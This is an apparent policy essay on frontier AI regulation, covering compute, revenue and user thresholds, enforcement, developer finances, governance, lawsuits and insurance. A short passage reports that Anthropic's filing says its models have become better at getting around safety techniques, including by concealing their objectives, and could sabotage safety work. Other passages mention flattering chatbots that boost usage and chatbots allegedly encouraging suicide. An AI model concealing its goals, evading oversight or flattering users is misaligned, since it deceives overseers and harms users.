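California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), bases developers' duties on both training compute and revenue. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who develops one must publish a short report with each release and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must notify a suitable authority within 24 hours.

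SB 53's heavier duties apply to developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments with each release, and normally report on internal use every three months. Only these large developers can be fined under SB 53, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

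New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer by compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, uses California's revenue test instead. It also cuts the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027 and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

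The reach of California's SB 53 depends as much on the kind of harm as on the size of the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The harm must also come from a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A chatbot that gave 1,000 people a day dangerous medical advice would not qualify, because each case is a separate incident and none of the three conditions applies. The law therefore hardly covers the everyday harms that grow with use. The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader and includes effects on public health and fundamental rights.

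### Number of users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the clearest example of a law that ties duties to reach. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot in that category (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

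OpenAI will have to assess risks to minors, elections, public security and users' mental and physical well-being every year and pay for an independent audit. Approved researchers will be able to request data to study these risks, a kind of access that chatbot researchers have lacked. The duties apply from January 2027, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

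It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The 159 million people used its web search, but many conversations involve no search, including many in which someone becomes deluded or dependent on the chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function, as a system related to search. If the Commission disagrees, the law will not cover much of the harm that researchers have tried to measure with randomised trials and usage data.

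Whether the strictest rules apply also depends on the type of service. A chatbot that neither searches the web nor publishes users' content may be outside them however popular it is. Claude had an estimated 245 million monthly users worldwide in May 2026, so it could pass the 45 million threshold only if more than 18 percent of them were in the EU. It would also have to count as a search engine or a platform.

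### Type of use

Some harms are serious even in a small service. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). The ban sensibly has no minimum number of users, because a "nudification" app with only 500 users can hurt hundreds of people, such as the users' classmates.

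Laws on companion chatbots also apply regardless of the operator's size. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to remind users every three hours that the companion is not human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, with fines of up to $15,000 a day. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure and extra protection for users known to be minors. People harmed by a violation of the California law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, it will also require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These laws apply to systems that can meet a user's social needs, so they may cover a general-purpose chatbot when people use it as a friend, but the boundary is hard to draw.

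In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules based on both use and size for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. The draft required a security assessment once a service had 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The monthly threshold was 1/450 of the DSA's, which makes sense for a service that people may depend on emotionally. The draft also required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over when a user explicitly mentioned suicide. The current law may differ from the draft.

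### Which models the triggers miss

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave new evidence that training compute is a poor guide to a model's ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable and Mythos are above 10²⁶ but that several Opus models are below it. Anthropic had earlier told the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model either.

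SB 53 has a large gap because most of its duties apply to particular models. If a developer has one model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and five trained with fewer, it must publish reports only on the first. The law encourages but does not require it to report critical safety incidents involving the other five, even if they have far more users. A developer with no model above the threshold has no duties under the law, whatever its revenue. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but developers can stop voluntary reporting when it becomes inconvenient.

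The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers most of these Claude models. But any fixed threshold loses its hold on a given level of ability as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for that level falls by a factor of g each year, a model that now needs C operations drops below a threshold T after:

years = ln(C / T) / ln(g)

If a model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today and the number needed falls by two-thirds each year, an equally capable model will no longer exceed California's threshold after one year and the EU's after about three.

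A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must raise such thresholds over time or deal with a large number of models. Raising them would reduce paperwork but would also exempt more of the efficient models.

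Four hypothetical cases show what each trigger would catch by itself.

| Case | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue | Over 45 million EU users | Companion chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiently trained chatbot with a billion users | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Very capable model that only the developer's staff use | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open-weight model from a small lab, used in thousands of apps | Possibly | No | No | Depends on the app |
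| Small companion app built on another company's model | No | No | No | Yes |

Revenue is a better measure than compute for the popular closed models, and regulators can check it in audited accounts. Outsiders cannot easily check compute, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. The number of users best tracks harms that grow with use, but the DSA counts the users of a service, not of a model. If 40 million Europeans use a model in its developer's chatbot and another 40 million use it through other companies' apps, a single flaw in the model can affect 80 million people without any service passing the DSA's threshold.

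California and New York could close part of the gap by applying the heavier duties to developers that pass either the compute or the revenue threshold, rather than only those that pass both. Tests of dangerous abilities could then apply to any very capable model, and duties to monitor real use could depend on how many people use the model. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify them.

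Another possible measure of ability is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers use it to set voluntary limits on their pace. A threshold based on loss would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, but Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that later teaches models to write code or solve scientific problems.

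### What experts wanted in 2024

Before most of these duties applied, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on which measures would work. The researchers took 27 measures from the literature and refined the list at a workshop. The experts judged how far each measure would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. Between 62 and 87 percent of them, depending on the risk, agreed that outside audits before release would be effective.

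The next table compares some of the most popular measures with the duties in the EU AI Act and the California and New York laws.

| Measure | Share of experts who agreed it would work | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Incident reports in all three |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | EU; California for large developers |
| Outside audit before release | 62–87% | No general duty |
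| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | California, for staff who manage critical safety risks |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% | No general duty; California lets developers set their own thresholds |

Legislators have mostly adopted disclosure requirements and have been slower to give outsiders a say in a release. SB 53 requires a large developer to state how much outside evaluators were involved, but does not require it to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Audits in Illinois and under the DSA are yearly, so a model can reach hundreds of millions of people before an auditor examines it.

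The survey is better evidence of what experts wanted than of what works. About 40 percent of the experts came from universities and about 40 percent from non-profit organisations, but only six (7.9 percent) worked in industry. The researchers also told the experts to make the generous assumptions that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would supervise it.

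### Evidence on enforcement

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in a public database for signs of compliance with nine provisions of the EU AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary American framework. It relied on keywords and details such as who had detected the incident. For 77.1 percent of the incidents, it found no evidence of the continuing monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

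That percentage does not measure how often companies broke the law. The monitoring duty was not in force when any of the incidents happened, and the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. News reports may also omit monitoring that a company did carry out.

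The study found at least partial compliance with the monitoring duty in 87.5 percent of the 24 incidents that an organisation's own monitoring detected, compared with 5.3 percent of the 456 that outsiders detected. Much of this difference follows from the definition, because the researchers used the method of detection as one of their signs of monitoring. The finding that organisations detected only 5 percent of the incidents themselves is more informative, although the true share is probably higher because problems that a company finds and fixes quietly seldom reach a public database.

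The most active federal regulator in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relies on a law that lets it act against companies of any size for unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure and limit the harm that companion chatbots do to children. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

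The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. An inquiry can uncover records that no disclosure law covers, though it does not show that a company broke the law. It also tends to come late, because the FTC usually investigates after people have complained.

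The EU has stronger formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, test models itself, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. But its "first tool of choice" is technical discussions with developers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A regulator can learn a lot from these discussions, but the public cannot see whether they led a developer to change anything. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

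No fine under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models appears to be public. Hajdari reports about €870 million in fines under the DSA, against the shopping sites AliExpress and Temu, mainly over illegal goods, and against the social network X, over content moderation and transparency. None was for a chatbot's conversations, but in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, so the DSA can also apply to an AI model through the platform that offers it.

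The size of the possible fines matters as much as their number. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum is $600 million under the AI Act and $1.2 billion under the DSA. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is less than half an hour of that company's revenue. If delaying a release for a week to finish a report would cost more than $1 million, a company that cares only about profit will pay the fine. A fixed fine deters a company less as it grows, whereas a fine based on turnover rises roughly with the company's reach, as the expected harm does.

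### Costs, delays and conflicting laws

Critics of such laws worry that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A cost of $5 million a year would be 1 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million but 10 percent for one with $50 million. Size thresholds largely solve this problem, but they leave out small developers with dangerous models. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies may pose a catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need another law. A lighter duty for all developers, such as reporting serious incidents, would cost little and fill some of this gap.

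The EU has instead reduced the burden on companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets, and set lower caps on their fines (Orrick, 2026, *EU AI Act Update*). Developers of general-purpose models can still face severe fines, because the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 million in annual turnover could be fined up to one and a half times that amount, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

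A more serious objection to thresholds based on users or revenue is that the duties come too late. ChatGPT had passed the DSA threshold by October 2025, when a spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Commission had begun an assessment. The designation took another ten months, and the duties begin four months after that. In those 14 months, a developer can release a new version to hundreds of millions of people and replace it several times. SB 53 has a similar delay because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A start-up that passes $500 million in February does not become a large developer until the following January, even if it has 100 million users by then.

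Legislators could shorten the delay by using forecasts. A developer that expects to pass a threshold within six months could prepare its risk assessment in advance, so that its duties could begin the day it does. Some forecasts would be wrong, and a few companies would do the work unnecessarily, but that seems a minor problem compared with leaving a fast-growing service unsupervised for a year.

In the United States, federal and state governments also disagree about who should make the rules. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). The case for a single standard is reasonable, because a developer that finds a serious fault has 72 hours to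 report it in New York and usually 15 days in California, and it may have to describe the same incident differently for each state. But filing two reports costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a weak national law that replaced both state laws would also remove protections.

Under SB 53, California can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least about as strict. The federal rule does not have to require a report to California, so a developer could satisfy both governments with one report to the federal government. If Congress passed a weaker rule without overriding state law, California's deadline would still apply.

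## What the developers' finances show about incentives and capacity

The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes between July and September 2026. That revenue could also pay for longer tests, more reviewers and damages to victims, if the company chose. Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. In June, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for its own listing, which it has since delayed, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Outsiders therefore know much less about OpenAI's finances.

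### Capital raised

Both companies have raised larger sums as they have grown. The table uses their own funding announcements. The revenue figures come from Anthropic's filings, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

| Company and date | Capital raised | Size at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | 250 million weekly users |
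| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion, in stages | 500 million weekly users |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion, partly in commitments | More than 900 million weekly users |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $1.4 billion in quarterly revenue |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $4.7 billion in quarterly revenue |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $11.6 billion in quarterly revenue |
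| Anthropic, November 2026 | $117.6 billion | $17.0 billion in quarterly revenue |

OpenAI raised about $26 per weekly user in October 2024 and about $136 per user in March 2026. It therefore has more money to protect each user, but its investors will also expect more revenue from each one.

The widely quoted total of $81.3 billion for Anthropic's November share sale covers only the first 980 million shares, sold at $83 each. The banks running the sale then bought another 147 million, bringing the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). It expects to keep about $117 billion from both sales after fees, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

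Anthropic already had $146.6 billion available at the end of September in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). With the new money, it would have about $264 billion, less whatever it has spent since. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter came from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Its operating loss was $567 million.

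### Computing commitments

Anthropic has promised to spend far more money than it has. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts its future leases at $417 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), from the same week, estimates its commitments at roughly $800 billion. (An S-1 is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public.) The two figures are compatible because the second also includes purchases of computing from cloud companies.

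Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) breaks down the total. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion in minimum purchases and $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started. Agreements after June added about $245 billion. These add up to $832 billion, which is only a rough check because the filing's categories overlap. The $417 billion probably exceeds the June lease figure because it includes some leases signed later.

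| Commitments | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, used or not | $276.2 billion | Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* |
| All purchases and leases, filing of 2 November | $895.4 billion | Rijo |
| All purchases and leases, filing of 10 November | $900.9 billion | EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) |

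Even the largest total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

The timing of Anthropic's payments for computing matters more than their total. Anthropic owes $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Revenue at the third quarter's pace would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's payments. The payments then average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic therefore has to sell much more AI than it does now just to pay for computers it has already ordered. It may reach that level of sales soon, since its revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter.

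Customers have made few commitments in return. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If the forecasts are accurate, there is about a one in ten chance that growth will be slower than the plan assumes.

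### Whether Anthropic could afford to wait

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic's computing commitments over 90 days come to about $17 billion. If it had no revenue, paying them would use about 7 percent of its $264 billion. It would also have to pay salaries and other bills, but a real delay would cost much less because customers would keep paying for older models. Anthropic could survive a delay of several months, but a developer with the same contracts and $5 billion in the bank could not.

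Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5, its best public model, gives some idea of the actual cost. The model was unavailable for 19 days, almost all of them in the second quarter, and Anthropic's revenue still rose by 144 percent that quarter. But the model had been on sale for only three days, so few customers depended on it yet.

Growth then slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz lists several possible reasons, including competition from GPT-6 Astra, weak reviews of some Claude models and the 30-day storage rule for Fable customers' data, which Anthropic introduced to detect misuse. If the rule drove away customers, Anthropic gave up revenue to keep a safeguard, although nobody has published an estimate of the amount.

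A developer that can afford a delay may still not want one. If news of the delay lowered the value of a $1 trillion company by 5 percent, shareholders would lose $50 billion, almost three times the cost of the 90 days of computing.

The money would also be available for damages. In the earlier judgment-proof example, a company needed $100 billion to have a full incentive to prevent a $100 billion accident, and Anthropic now has more than that. However, its suppliers might claim the same money. Suppose an accident causes $100 billion in damages and drives away so many customers that suppliers are left with $300 billion in unpaid claims. If all creditors share $264 billion in proportion to their claims, each receives 66 percent of what it is owed, so the victims get $66 billion. Long supply contracts can therefore weaken the protection a large bank balance seems to offer, especially if the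 accident also destroys the business.

### Spending on safety

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish its total spending on safety. A total would be hard to define, because the same work may make a model both more reliable and more useful. But the companies could report narrower figures, such as the cost of filters, the number of people who review flagged conversations, and the share of research computing used for safety.

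A rough calculation suggests that filters are cheap compared with delays. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, by Kahn's account. If filters added 5 percent, they would have cost $120 million, or less than 1 percent of revenue. Anthropic took in more than $120 million in a single day in the third quarter. A developer under commercial pressure would therefore be more likely to shorten delays than to skimp on filters.

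Computing power for research is more contested, and a developer that has more of it does not necessarily give more to safety researchers. Anthropic has told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply, so chips used for safety tests cannot serve paying customers. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give its "superalignment" team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

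Some of the new wealth is supposed to go to public causes. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. NPR reports that each holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, so the pledges would come to more than $112 billion. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26 percent of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025. The foundation announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to resilience against the effects of AI.

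These sums could pay for a great deal of outside safety research, which is one of the better arguments that capital helps. But they do little to change a founder's incentives, because a founder who plans to give shares to charity still wants them to be valuable. Researchers who depend on such gifts may also hesitate to criticise the company.

### Pressure to grow

Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Price competition makes this harder, since price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Computing shortages have also pushed the company towards longer contracts. It spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which costs much more than capacity ordered years ahead. Committing early is a sensible way to cut costs, but it makes slowing down later more expensive.

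Several companies that bought Anthropic shares privately also sell it chips or computing. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers financing to help pay the rent on it, and in November bought about $1 billion of shares, according to Zinner. Google can still provide another $10 billion in financing if certain conditions are met. These investors' shares carry almost no votes, but a supplier that also lends money can influence a company without voting. A supplier earns more when Anthropic needs more computers, so it has a financial reason to favour growth even when other shareholders would accept a pause.

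How a company charges also affects how much use it wants. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs more to serve with every message, so the developer loses little if that person chats less. With advertising, each extra conversation can bring in money. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT for some American users, and promised that the ads would not influence answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health. Those rules still leave the company with a reason to prolong conversations.

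There is some direct evidence that OpenAI set usage targets. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal by fixing bugs or by making the chatbot more flattering.

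Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. The law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that a safety decision that hurts profits will lower the share price and give investors reason to pressure the company. Such a decision would also cost employees money. But employees who have already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares can more easily afford to resign in protest.

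### Looser safety promises

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough in time. Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise in its original form. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and places some of the strictest safeguards in the second group. It also introduces regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a public list of safety goals.

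Anthropic gave three main reasons. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had become less willing to regulate, and a single company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI advanced.

Gan's race model partly supports that last argument, since one lab slowing down alone reduced the risk much less than a common rule did, though even the smaller reduction is worth having. Outsiders could also check whether Anthropic had kept a firm promise, and the risk reports do not replace that check. The new policy requires more disclosure but gives the company more freedom to decide how to act on what it discloses.

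OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. It reserved the right to relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it said so publicly and judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. If every developer adopts such a clause, the least careful company can lower the standard for all.

According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically faster progress attributable to AI. If it does, its response will be better evidence of its priorities than the policy's wording.

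Money alone probably does not explain the change, although Anthropic had announced its $30 billion funding round only 12 days before version 3. In the same month, it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. A company that simply put revenue first would probably have allowed those uses.

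The financial records cannot show what either developer would have done with less money. Investors give the most capital to developers whose models are already the most capable and popular, so money, danger and competition all increase together. A poorer Anthropic might have kept its promise because it had fewer contracts to honour, or dropped it sooner because it needed the sales. If OpenAI had been short of cash, it might have released GPT-6.1 Astra instead of shelving it, or might never have trained it. No two developers have similar models and rivals but very different amounts of money, so a fair comparison is not possible.

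Researchers could at least test whether developers became less cautious as financial pressure grew if they had internal minutes of release decisions. The minutes would need to record which revenue forecasts the decision-makers had seen and whether delays became shorter after large contracts.

### What Anthropic told investors about delays

Before each release, Anthropic's testers analyse abilities that could help attackers. According to Sharma's account of the prospectus, the part of the S-1 written for investors, the results may lead the company to delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. Anthropic also warned investors that its safeguards may be inadequate and that it may not correctly identify which abilities need restricting.

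Anthropic also disclosed problems with its existing models. They have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and the company may become less able to measure their alignment. They also write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect it (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A prospectus is a weak guide to how likely these events are, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. However, disclosing the risks makes it hard for the company to claim later that nobody foresaw them.

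Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its safety views are a business risk because they could lead to investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts. It also listed the possible return of export controls on its models as a risk (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A developer may therefore lose money for being cautious even if its customers do not mind.

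On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that models are safe and under human control. Mowshowitz had read the S-1 filing as more conditional, with Anthropic letting outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but making the other changes involved in slowing down only if the rest of the industry does too. The promise and the filing would lead to different decisions if Anthropic came to doubt a model's safety or its control over it while rivals were releasing theirs.

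### Who can stop a release

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the risks have been assessed well enough and whether to go ahead. But the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable. This check is useful because a company in a race could use that argument to justify almost anything.

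The trust is Anthropic's most unusual safeguard. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, a majority that could replace a chief executive who insisted on an unsafe release.

The trust's formal power has not always given it a majority in practice. In early October 2026, one of the four board seats it fills was vacant, leaving three directors it had chosen and three others. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so management could have won a vote even if all of the trust's directors opposed it. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not really an AI safety body.

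The seven co-founders control most other shareholder decisions through a jointly held special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. The share was meant to protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. That protection could help the founders delay a model if investors object, but it does not restrain founders who want to release one quickly.

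The founders can also dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders joins them, so any one founder can block this. Tallarita worries that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over a release. Outside shareholders would struggle to defend the trust in court. According to Sharma, they must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year to enforce its terms, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

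Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation constrains it less than the name suggests. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, cites experts who say the company has wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue over how the directors weigh profit against the company's purpose and the people it affects, so a user harmed by the chatbot cannot sue on those grounds.

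OpenAI's formal rules are stricter. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business, and its safety committee can halt a release. Under a 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. However, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the business when the arrangement began, so the foundation may not provide much of an independent check.

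OpenAI's history shows that a legal power can have little effect in practice. Its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The causes of the dispute are still contested, and it was not about a particular release. But a board that wants to stop a model will need staff support, and Anthropic's employees now have $232 billion at stake.

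### Lawsuits and settlements

Lawsuits give developers a financial reason to prevent harm to users. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. Seven more suits followed that November, four of them over deaths and one brought by Allan Brooks.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several cases over harm to teenagers, including one brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide. A federal judge had earlier allowed most of that case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies did not disclose the terms. Confidential settlements can compensate a family quickly, but they prevent other developers, insurers and researchers from learning how much the companies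 paid for the harm.

The clearest public figure for what a harm has cost a developer comes from copyright. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books, or about $3,000 a book. That was more than its revenue for the quarter. A year later, it would have been about eight days' revenue. The authors had two advantages that someone who delayed seeing a doctor on a chatbot's advice does not have. The law set a minimum payment per book, and they could show which books the company had taken.

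These differences can make expected liability very small compared with the harm. Suppose a chatbot contributes to 1,000 deaths and courts would award $10 million for each. Compensation for every death would total $10 billion, or about 54 days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If only one family in 20 sues and wins, the company would pay $500 million, less than three days' revenue.

Some plaintiffs want to change what developers do rather than receive money. In November 2026, nonprofit groups in California asked a court to bar five groups of AI developers from developing or deploying more capable systems, according to EconoTimes. A court order could have a much larger effect than a damages award, but the plaintiffs must persuade a judge to grant one because of harm that has mostly not happened yet.

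### Insurance

Insurers have begun to limit their coverage of claims involving AI. In 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude such claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI models, and those companies may then have to pay for a model's mistakes themselves.

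Correlated failures help explain this caution. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for up to $5 million each, and each company has a 1 percent chance of a full claim each year. The expected annual cost is $500 million. If the companies' failures are independent, even a bad year would cost only about $600 million. If they all use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer owes $50 billion. The insurer would therefore have to hold far more capital or charge far more than it would need to cover the average loss.

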